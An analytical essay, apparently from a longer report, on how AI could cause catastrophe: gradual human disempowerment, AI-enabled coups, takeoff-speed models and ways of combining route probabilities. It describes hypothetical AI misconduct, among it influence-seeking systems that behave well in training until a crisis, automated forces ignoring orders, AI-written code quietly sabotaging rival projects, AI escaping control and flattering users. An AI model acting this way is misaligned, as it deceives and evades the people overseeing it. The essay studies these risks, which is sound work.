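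No AI system has yet caused deaths on anything like Sotala's scale, and Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself. That record is more reassuring about past models than about the next few years, because biological attacks were rare before AI and expert-level help has been available for only a short time. If AI makes an attack feasible for many more people, defenders will need much of their protection in place beforehand.

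## Could people lose control gradually, with no single takeover?

People could also lose control of their future without anyone attacking them. They might hand one decision after another to AI systems, with a good reason each time, and later find that they can't take the decisions back.

### Christiano's two scenarios

Christiano described two versions of this in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first begins with the fact that people are better at pursuing goals they can measure. For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the campaign has succeeded.

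Machine learning widens this gap because it can try an enormous number of strategies. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime and end up with a system that suppresses complaints. Investors might own shares in very profitable companies while their AI advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world. People would catch some of these failures and choose better measures. Christiano expects the systems to become too complicated for people to correct without more AI, and that AI would also pursue something measurable. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while.

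His second scenario adds AI systems that seek influence. Such systems have a reason to perform well in training, because developers keep and use the ones that do. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce them. He finds it somewhat reassuring that training changes AI gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it could fake them.

Influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as people could recover from their failure. Once society depended on them too heavily, a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster could make a few fail, and the disruption could spread to other systems. Control could also disappear without visible destruction; for example, military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

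This second scenario ends with AI in charge, but it doesn't need the planned rebellion of many copies that Karnofsky imagined, because the same crisis could give many separate systems a reason to stop cooperating at about the same time.

### Many services and no single agent

Advanced AI might not have lasting goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general ability comes from a large collection of specialised systems. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service stops when it finishes the document, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal would keep looking for ways to advance that goal.

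AI research can be divided in the same way. One service might suggest new designs, while others write the code and run the tests. Shah's (2019) summary of Drexler's report describes how such services could together cause an intelligence explosion before anyone had built a general agent. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler called agents useful products that are not central to his picture.

A world of AI services would avoid some dangers, since a program that stops when its task is done isn't planning to escape. But it would do little to preserve people's influence. Drexler expects services to allow gradual and potentially thorough automation of human work. If a thousand services did all the work of a government ministry, the minister could lose track of that work as easily as if one agent did it.

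### Handing over power willingly

Owners have ordinary commercial reasons to let this happen. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that companies automate a job when a machine can do it more cheaply, faster or with fewer mistakes. The remaining jobs need flexibility, so each round of automation increases the reward for building more general AI and putting it in charge.

*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* lists reasons somebody might deliberately free an AI from human control. They might want to keep up with competitors, commit a crime or give the AI the freedom they think it deserves. They might also be confident that it is safe, or so desperate that they no longer care.

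An AI could take control of a company without anyone formally giving it power. Sotala imagines an AI that only gives advice, but whose advice has never been wrong. A manager who rejects the advice and turns out to be mistaken may lose their job, while one who follows it has an excuse if things go badly. As a result, managers always follow the advice, even though they are still free to reject it.

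Gradual loss of control is hard to prevent because following good advice is usually sensible. After ten years of doing so, a company might have no one left who could recognise a bad recommendation. Taking the time to check may also put it behind competitors that follow their own advisers without delay.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed argument that people could lose control gradually. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also simply by being necessary to them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. AI that replaced people throughout society would remove it.

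Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and about 60 per cent of output has gone to workers for over a century. Companies make coffee because people want it and have wages to spend on it. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages and, with them, most of their influence over what companies produce.

Companies would have strong reasons to replace people with AI even if nobody wanted people to lose control. They can copy software quickly and don't have to pay it a minimum wage, and a company that insisted on human approval for every decision could lose business to one that didn't. Expecting automation can also speed it up. If students stop training for a job because they expect AI to take it, employers will soon have to use AI.

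Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people control 95 per cent of the world's wealth, and AI systems that serve nobody's interests control the other 5 per cent. If people's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and the AI systems' by 20 per cent, people will be more than four times as rich after 30 years, but will control only about 26 per cent of the total. They would probably not feel poor, but they could become poor later if the AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

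**The state.** Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this need encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. They compare a future state funded by taxes on AI profits to countries funded by oil, whose governments can often ignore their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy. Institutions that arose partly because governments needed their people may survive after that need is gone, if they are already strong.

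Automated police and armies would remove another safeguard. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the people its soldiers come from risks a coup. AI could replace those soldiers and help the government stop protests before they start. If AI wrote and interpreted the laws, they might become so complicated that citizens couldn't understand them without AI. Elections could continue, but winning one might not give a politician much control over what the state did.

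**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that killed all its followers would die with them. This has limited how harmful ideologies can become. AI systems that created ideas and passed them to one another could remove this limit. They could also test far more messages than any human propagandist, leaving people less time to learn to resist the ones that worked.

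A small example began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

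These institutions might not keep one another in check. A government could tax AI companies, for instance, and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. Those people could still buy what they needed, but they would now depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. Meanwhile, the companies could use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

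### Gradual damage and sudden collapse

The gradual route could still end abruptly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's prospects. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

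In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) writes that the disruptions in Kasirzadeh's main scenario include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic instability and the erosion of trust and rights. The final trigger might be small, so an analyst who classified catastrophes by their last event could blame a bank failure or a power cut and overlook years of earlier damage by AI.

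Kasirzadeh describes a collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are most concerned that institutions may keep working very efficiently but stop serving people. Manual backups and spare capacity would help prevent a collapse, but they would do much less to make an efficient government listen to its citizens.

### A few people with obedient AI

People could also use AI to take power deliberately. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that outperforms top experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack. It wouldn't have to be superintelligent in general. It could be perfectly obedient, and plotters would find it useful because it obeyed them. Even dictators now need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI could do much of their work.

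Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier:

- Leaders could have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them.
- Developers could build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A small group could have exclusive access to the most useful capabilities.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Davidson described three ways a group or leader could seize power. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, or a private group could build its own automated force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle checks on their power. This last route might take years and be hard to distinguish from ordinary politics until late.

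Better alignment won't prevent a coup if it only makes AI follow its owner's orders more reliably. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access for several independent groups. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Some of this advice may conflict with efforts to prevent biological attacks, because each additional group with access could misuse the system or let it leak.

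### Would people let it happen?

Davidson is much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about coups or power-seeking AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he calls rough notes, he points out that people own the companies and machines, so if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to those owners. Competition doesn't change this, because an owner can let AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. The owners would therefore keep their influence, though most people might lose theirs.

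This is a good objection to the claim that *everyone* would lose power. One reply is that ownership doesn't guarantee control, as in Christiano's example of misled investors. Kulveit and colleagues also cite England's landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. But that example partly supports Davidson, because the entrepreneurs were people who could legally own what they built. To take power from their owners, AI systems would need either similar rights or owners who no longer understood what was happening to their property.

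Davidson also expects aligned AI to protect people's interests. Leaders with truthful advisers would learn that they were about to lose control, and they might be few enough to agree on a way to avoid it. He thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, since people are often selfish and incompetent. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

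The best reply to Davidson comes from his own attempt to defend the opposite view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, spread across several rival countries or blocs, selling systems that don't seek power but aren't fully truthful either. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and treat warnings as insults, and fewer and fewer people insist on honest AI. The technology for good advice exists, but too few people want it. Davidson doubts that such half-aligned AI would last, because millions of AI systems could be working on the problem and might solve it, unless they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

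Some of this disagreement is about values. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) rejects any future in which AI or a small unelected group controls humanity, even if everyone is well off. Someone who holds this view would object to giving up control even to an AI that made better decisions.

The most obvious objection is that owners and voters would notice the problem and reverse course. Davidson argues that people will understand a gradual danger better as it develops, so much of the work can wait until then. Jedlička accuses Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, of treating people as passive onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths, because workers have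 stronger protections in the European Union, for example, than in the United States.

This history makes an unopposed decline unlikely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The looms and threshing machines stayed in use. A country that restricted AI might fall behind its rivals economically and militarily, and strikes lose their force once employers no longer need the strikers. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Resistance would therefore have the best chance of succeeding while people's votes and labour still mattered, which might be before most people saw any need for it.

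### How would anyone know?

The argument is hard to test because a gradual loss of control has no clear end point. Kasirzadeh leaves open how much damage society could take before reaching a critical threshold. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as the share of income that goes to workers, the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws.

None of these measures alone can show that people have lost control, since AI could make most decisions while people could still easily overrule it. A more direct test is to try to take some decisions back. A hospital could try to run without its AI scheduler for a week, or a legislature could ban a particular use of AI and check whether companies and government agencies stopped.

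The case for this route would strengthen if workers' share of income fell far below 60 per cent, governments became less responsive as it fell, and attempts to reverse automation kept failing. It would weaken if AI did most of the work but income remained widely spread, voters could still end unpopular uses of AI, and countries that restricted AI kept up with their rivals.

Rising wages would be poor evidence against a gradual loss of control. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow during the early stages of automation and then collapse before AI can do every task. Public satisfaction would also be weak evidence, since AI might be very good at keeping people satisfied.

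### Why takeoff speed matters differently

A slower takeoff is safer with most other routes, but when people lose control gradually, the extra time also lets them become more dependent on AI. Companies can dismiss the staff who know how to work without AI, and a generation can grow up without learning those skills.

A faster takeoff would have mixed effects on this route. Christiano thinks that rapid progress would make the two problems he describes worse, but that if it were fast enough, they would arise inside an AI laboratory before AI had spread through society. A coup, by contrast, doesn't need widespread adoption, and a large lead over everyone else would make it easier.

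Gradual loss of control could also happen without any takeoff. If AI stopped improving once it could do most jobs about as well as people, employers could still replace their staff over the following decades.

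## How do takeoff models represent the routes, and how can they be combined?

A takeoff model can only estimate the danger from routes its builders put into it. Of four well-known models, two simulate how fast AI will improve, one maps the disagreements between experts, and one sorts possible disasters without giving any of them a probability or a date.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, so his starting point is AI that could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output.

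Davidson's full report, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published, models takeoff as a distance covered at some speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the training methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the chips, effective compute doubles. His best guess is that AI able to do every task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

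The speed depends on how quickly three things grow: the quality of training methods, the computing power a dollar buys, and spending on the largest training run. In a simple version of the model without help from AI, effective compute grows about 3.2-fold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully and including more of the bottlenecks lengthens this to about twelve years. When AI also helps with research and raises economic output, the increase takes five years.

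Davidson then ran the model many times with different plausible inputs. The median takeoff lasted about three years. Takeoff lasted less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve years in another tenth. The median is shorter than his single best guess partly because the distance can't be very large if human-level AI is fairly easy to build.

The model focuses on the period before full automation. Davidson guesses that superintelligence would follow less than a year after that. Human-level AI could increase the effort going into better training methods more than tenfold, and the efficiency of those methods was already doubling about once a year.

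The simulation assumes that capability rises smoothly with research effort, and it ignores the delay between developing AI and using it. It can estimate when AI will do as much thinking as ten billion people, but not when AI will become superhuman at deception or when a misaligned system could kill everyone. Davidson believes AI at his end point could very likely disempower humanity, but this is his judgment, not a result of the model.

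### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, concentrates on AI research and carries its simulation all the way to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has five milestones:

- **Automated Coder.** AI can replace an AI company's entire coding staff.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** AI can also match the company's best researcher at choosing experiments and learning from them, so it can do all the research.
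- **Superintelligent AI Researcher.** AI surpasses the best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence.** AI surpasses the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

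"Research taste", or judgment about which experiments are worth running, separates the second milestone from the first. Once a company is short of computing power for experiments, faster coding helps it less and less, while better taste still helps it learn more from each experiment. Whether takeoff is fast therefore depends largely on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become hard to find.

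In the median case in December 2025, if only taste had been improving, each doubling of research speed would have taken 20 per cent longer than the last. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take 13 years. But in 38 per cent of the simulations, the doublings got quicker. If each took 30 per cent less time than the one before, as in the group's earlier model, all ten would take less than 20 months. The full simulation also adds new computers every year, which shortens the slow cases.

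The group first estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the date could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on a single uncertain input, which sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling of task length becomes.

An August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project adds two other ways to estimate the date. One extends the growth of AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses "coding uplift", or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster in the group, estimates that the current uplift is 2. He thinks that the part above 1 doubles every five months and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. That part would therefore have to grow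 from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would arrive around May 2028. He had already moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

All three methods give similar dates, which is mildly reassuring. But the same few people chose the inputs for each, and they accept that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

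The new version also simulates the training run needed to turn a better method into a better model, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. The forecasts now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out the chance that governments will slow it down. The simulation also leaves out any speedup from AI in chip design or production, which the forecasters try to correct for by hand.

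### A map of the disagreement

In the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project's network, a link between two disputed claims means that one is evidence about the other, not necessarily that one causes the other. For example, if human-level AI arrives soon, that counts as evidence in the model that few breakthroughs were needed.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a model of the passage from AI just below human level to superintelligence. Human-level AI here means machines that, individually or together, can do almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do. The model's inputs are beliefs about the nature of intelligence, what type of human-level AI will come and when, and how much spare hardware will be available. The project summarizes a view of takeoff by its answers to four questions.

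| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will capability jump near human level without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How will the world economy grow? | Faster and faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Faster and faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | It will double every few weeks or months | It will double over years or longer |
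| Will many AI systems be about equally powerful? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Christiano is closer to Yudkowsky on the first question and to Hanson on the second and fourth, so a single scale from "fast" to "slow" would misplace him.

The model allows for an explosion through software if improvements don't become steeply harder, intelligence has no ceiling close to human level, and progress is limited mainly by intelligence rather than by physical processes. It also allows for an explosion through hardware, in which AI designs better chips that can run more AI, which then designs still better chips. The number of AI systems could grow explosively this way even if no individual system became more capable. According to the project's notes, the two loops together might cause an explosion even if neither is strong enough alone. The model doesn't yet represent that case.

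If there is no explosion, the model estimates the new rate of economic growth mainly from the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On that basis alone, the next shift would make the economy double every few days or weeks. Two earlier shifts are little evidence for such a forecast, and the project adjusts it according to how easily intelligence improves. According to the project, slow politics and regulation also need more attention than they get in the model.

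The project treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly one quantity. This simplification is reasonable for asking whether AI will far surpass people, but it makes the model poorly suited to assessing the danger from an AI with narrow abilities, because an AI that is brilliant at virology and mediocre at everything else has no clear position on a single scale. Other parts of the project cover misalignment and the ways advanced AI could fail, using the takeoff results as inputs.

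### Sotala's menu of scenarios

Sotala's scheme contains no simulation. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* offers five choices, and an analyst builds a scenario by picking an option from each:

- The AI gains either a decisive strategic advantage or only a major one, which is enough for a catastrophe but not for world domination.
- It turns against people at a low level of capability or waits until it has a high one.
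- Its power comes from an individual takeoff, a collective takeoff, a few crucial capabilities or a gradual shift in power.
- It escapes, somebody releases it, or it remains confined but is effectively in control.
- There is one such AI or there are several.

These options produce 48 combinations, even without the second choice, which is a matter of degree. Some make little sense, but others are easy to overlook. In one of Sotala's examples, an AI gains a decisive advantage without escaping. Google follows the AI's strategic advice until the company is too powerful for society to stop, while code the AI wrote quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects.

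Sotala aims to answer critics who say that stories of AI takeover depend on too many details. The critics are right about any single story, since each added detail makes it less likely. But showing that the classic takeover is far-fetched addresses only one combination. The scheme's weakness is that it gives no way to tell a likely combination from an absurd one.

### What the models leave out

| Route | Davidson | AI Futures Project | Modeling Transformative AI Risk | Sotala |
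|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Included, mainly up to full automation | Included, as the main subject | Included, through software or hardware | Included, as one source of power |
| Superhuman AI without self-improvement | Steady growth included, jumps omitted | Partly included, when the feedback fizzles and more computers do the rest | Jumps included, steady growth treated roughly | Included only through spare hardware or greater speed |
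| Large numbers of human-level systems | Counts their work, omits conflict with people | Omits conflict with people | Growth in numbers included, conflict left to other parts | Included, as a collective takeoff |
| A few dangerous skills | Omitted | Omitted, except skill at AI research | No separate place on its single scale | Included if the AI acts for itself |
| Gradual loss of control | Automation included, loss of control omitted | Omitted | Left to other parts | Included |

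The two simulations are most precise about an intelligence explosion but contain almost nothing about the biological and cyber skills that AI companies already test for. An analyst who relied on them could find that a fast takeoff is unlikely and wrongly conclude that catastrophe is unlikely too.

None of the four models properly accounts for human misuse. Sotala's third choice includes biological warfare, but his fourth concerns how the AI becomes free to act. A terrorist using an obedient biology AI fits badly there, because that AI never needs autonomy. Any analysis that combines these models has to add misuse separately.

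Davidson and the AI Futures Project both model feedback from AI to AI research, so their results are competing estimates of the same route. If one model implied a 10 per cent chance of an explosion and another 20 per cent, a sensible combined figure would normally lie between them. Adding the figures would count the same risk twice, and the total would rise with each new model published.

### How the starting point changes the answer

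Before comparing forecasts, an analyst has to check that they cover the same span. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) gives two sets of his personal probabilities, one for the economy's cognitive tasks and one for the tasks in AI research, both covering the span from 20 to 100 per cent automation. These probabilities adjust the simulation's results for some of what it omits.

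| Takeoff lasts less than | Counting the economy's tasks | Counting AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | About 25% | About 10% |
| 3 years | About 50% | About 30% |
| 10 years | About 80% | About 70% |

The gap arises because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before most other work. AI has plenty of code to learn from, the work is mostly digital, and AI researchers understand their own jobs better than anyone else's. By the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing far more than a fifth of AI research, so progress would be fast. The period measured for AI research starts earlier, when AI is helping less, so it includes more years of slow progress.

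Suppose AI can do a fifth of AI research in January 2030 and all of it by July 2033. Suppose it can also do a fifth of the economy's tasks in January 2033 and all of them by October 2033. The same takeoff then lasts three and a half years if measured by AI research, but nine months if measured by the economy's tasks.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30 per cent chance to less than a year passing between the Automated Coder and superintelligence. Davidson's 25 per cent is for a different period. Lifland's starts when AI automates coding and ends at superintelligence, well after Davidson's ends. The two forecasts could therefore differ a great deal about any particular year, even though the percentages are close.

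Davidson's figures also depend on how hard human-level AI is to build. He assumed a median of 10^36 arithmetic operations to train it with 2020 methods. With a median of 10^31, his estimated probability of a takeoff in under a year rises from 25 to 40 per cent.

He also distinguishes what AI could do from what people use it for. If AI is aligned, he expects it to take around three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of the economy's tasks to being able to do them all. He expects actual use to take around ten years to rise from 20 per cent of tasks to over 95, because workers would resist, regulators would hesitate, and people would be reluctant to let AI make important decisions. A misaligned AI might not wait for permission, so its impact could come much more suddenly.

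The right span therefore depends on the route. Capability is the better measure for a hostile superintelligence or a dangerous biology model, because neither has to spread through the economy first. Use matters more for a gradual loss of control.

### Adding up the routes

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes two ways of modeling the probability of a disaster. In a conjunctive model, several conditions must all hold, so the disaster can't be more likely than the least likely condition. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is conjunctive, with six conditions. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely one. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* cites Soares's view of AI risk as an example, and notes that real disasters can mix the two forms.

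AI catastrophe is a mixture of this kind. Each route is a chain of conditions, and any one complete chain is enough to cause a catastrophe. For a biological attack, an analyst might give a 50 per cent chance that AI provides the missing skill, a 20 per cent chance that somebody then uses it to attack, and a 50 per cent chance that defences fail against that attack. Multiplying these gives a 5 per cent chance for the whole chain.

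Suppose the analyst ends up with these figures for the rest of the century, which are purely illustrative:

- superintelligence, however it arises: 10 per cent
- AI with a few dangerous skills: 5 per cent
- gradual loss of control: 5 per cent
- large numbers of human-level systems: 3 per cent

The first figure combines two of the five routes, because a takeover by superintelligence would be much the same catastrophe whether or not AI had improved itself. That leaves four catastrophes, and the chance of at least one depends on how they overlap.

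| Relationship between the routes | Calculation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No two can both happen | 10 + 5 + 5 + 3 | 23% |
| They are independent | 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97) | About 21% |
| The smaller ones happen only where the largest also does | The largest figure alone | 10% |

If the four estimates are right, no other relationship can take the total below 10 per cent or above 23.

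Adding the figures would be correct if each were the chance that a route causes the *first* catastrophe, since only one can be first. Counting only the first catastrophe works well for human extinction, but less well for a pandemic that kills ten million people, because another catastrophe could follow.

The last row matters when one story appears under several headings. For example, an analyst who enters a story about a superintelligence killing people with an engineered virus under both superintelligence and biology counts it twice. One remedy is to enter each story once, under whichever route first made the catastrophe possible. This story belongs under dangerous skills if the AI's skill in biology would have been enough years earlier, and under superintelligence if the AI could succeed only because it outmanoeuvred every government on Earth.

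### Causes that the routes share

The routes are probably not independent, because several share causes, so evidence about one route should change an analyst's estimates for others. A race between companies or countries would weaken safeguards against nearly all of them. If alignment proved easy, there would be less danger from superintelligence and from hostile groups of human-level systems, though terrorists could still misuse an obedient AI.

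Suppose that all the danger comes from a world in which governments and companies fail to cooperate on safeguards, and that this world has a 20 per cent chance. The four original estimates of 10, 5, 5 and 3 per cent then imply chances of 50, 25, 25 and 15 per cent within that world. If the routes are independent within it, the chance of at least one catastrophe there is 76 per cent. The overall chance is then 15 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if the routes are fully independent.

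The implication for prevention matters more than the lower total. If the routes are independent, removing the danger from superintelligence would still leave a 12.5 per cent chance of catastrophe from the other three. In the example with a shared cause, an agreement that ended the failure to cooperate would remove all the danger.

Some links between routes are negative. A small early disaster might persuade governments to restrict AI, which would make later disasters less likely. Keeping powerful models in very few hands would hinder terrorists but help anyone planning a coup.

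Automated AI research is a shared cause that deserves separate treatment, because it could speed up every other route even though none of them requires it:

- AI researchers might find the missing component that produces a jump in capability.
- They might make models cheaper to run. If each copy needed a tenth of the computing power, the 4 million copies that OpenAI's chips could have run on Karnofsky's figures would become 40 million.
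- They might improve AI's skill at biology or hacking before defenders had prepared for the previous model.
- They might make AI better and cheaper than human staff sooner, so that organisations handed over decisions before they had learned how to supervise it.

An analyst can deal with this by estimating the probability of each route twice, once assuming that AI research speeds up sharply and once assuming that it doesn't. Say a catastrophic biological attack has a 9 per cent chance with the speed-up and a 3 per cent chance without it, and the speed-up has a one-in-three chance. The weighted average is 5 per cent, the figure in the earlier list. That figure already includes the risk of attacks that self-improvement would make possible, so adding them again under "intelligence explosion" would count them twice.

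Estimates of this kind are also more useful to a government than a single total. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers learn little from a bare 20 per cent forecast, because they can't tell from it whether anything they do would change the probability. They recommend forecasts that depend on particular choices, such as an investment or a diplomatic agreement. They also want outsiders to test influential takeoff models as rigorously as experts test climate and economic models. Until that happens, it is safer to use the models to identify scenarios to prepare for than to rely on them for exact probabilities.

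### Which danger would come first?

| Route | When it could first cause a catastrophe | Most useful warning | How the warning could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few dangerous skills | Before human-level AI | Tests of each model before release | Nobody tests for the skill that matters |
| Gradual loss of control | It starts before human-level AI and may take decades | Failed attempts to take decisions back | Each step looks useful and harmless |
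| Intelligence explosion | Soon after AI automates most AI research | The share of research that AI does, and the pace of progress | The figures belong to companies, and little time may remain |
| Large numbers of human-level systems | After human-level AI, once there are enough chips | Chip counts, and agents caught coordinating | The copies behave well until they act together |
| Superhuman AI without self-improvement | Perhaps decades after human-level AI, or suddenly after a jump | The trend in capability | A jump breaks the trend |

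Dangerous skills will probably come first, because an AI doesn't need to be good at everything to have one. Companies already apply their stricter biological and cyber safeguards to models that still make elementary mistakes in ordinary work. Tests before release can give months of warning about a skill, but an attack that uses it may come without warning.

The tests also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. In December 2026, after recent advances in code-breaking, the American government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Zvi Mowshowitz was still waiting for the details when he wrote *AI #197*, but he concluded that AI will gain abilities people weren't considering. He thinks a fixed list of what AI can do is a bad premise to start from.

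AI's effect on the economy might provide a warning before AI could take over. Davidson expects AI to be able to do more than 60 per cent of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85 per cent, before it could disempower humanity. If people were using it for even a small part of that work, the effect would be hard to miss. However, he gives about a 15 per cent chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it becomes able to disempower humanity, either because its capabilities grow too fast for businesses to keep up or because companies keep their best models for their own research. He describes this estimate as especially uncertain.

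Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant early indicator of an explosion. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of that research, or if it can independently complete software projects that take several weeks. AI companies are in the best position to measure this, but each has commercial reasons not to share the results. Sarma and colleagues suggest common reporting standards, so that no company has to reveal its figures alone.

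The order in the table can change. If Davidson is right that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within a year, large numbers of human-level systems could be the main danger for at most a year, but they could remain so for decades if AI levelled off near human ability. Evidence against a fast takeoff can therefore lower an analyst's estimate for the superintelligence route and raise it for the route through many human-level systems.

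### Is a slow takeoff safer?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that many people at the company think the safest combination is for human-level AI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the best case for this view, though its authors don't fully accept it.

They argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, governments could respond to problems they had actually seen, and each generation of AI could help make the next one safe. It might therefore be worth starting earlier to get a slower takeoff, since waiting could let spare hardware build up, which would make a later takeoff more abrupt. A commenter objects that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the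 technology.

The argument is strongest for an intelligence explosion. If a company produced a new generation of models every three months, a three-year takeoff would give people twelve generations to study, while a three-month takeoff would give them only one. A slower takeoff would also let more competitors catch up, so more projects could make a fatal mistake. But most safety work needs time above all, and for this route the extra time probably reduces the danger more than the extra competitors increase it.

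For AI that surpasses people through ordinary research, smooth progress matters at least as much as slow progress. Ten years of slow progress followed by a large jump could be more dangerous than three years of rapid but steady improvement, because the jump would leave no intermediate systems to learn from. A temporary ban on large training runs might slow progress for a while but make the next step larger, if companies kept buying chips during the ban and had spare hardware when it ended.

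A slow takeoff has a more mixed effect when the danger comes from large numbers of human-level systems. It would give people time to learn how groups of AI agents behave and to build defences. It would also prolong the period in which AI systems are as capable as people and keep growing in number. OpenAI's stock of computing power grew about 16-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Even much slower growth would produce an enormous population of AI systems over a decade, and businesses would find it harder every year to switch them off.

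The claim fails most clearly for a gradual loss of control, because the extra time also lets people become more dependent on AI. Extra time helps only if people use some of it to maintain the skills they would need without AI.

A slow takeoff could mean more years of exposure to AI with a few dangerous skills. Suppose such AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year until much stronger AI provides a reliable defence. The total chance is about 3 per cent over three years and about 18 per cent over twenty. People could use the twenty years to improve their defences, but they would have to cut the average yearly chance to about 0.15 per cent to bring the total back down to 3 per cent. That may be achievable in cybersecurity but would be much harder in biology.
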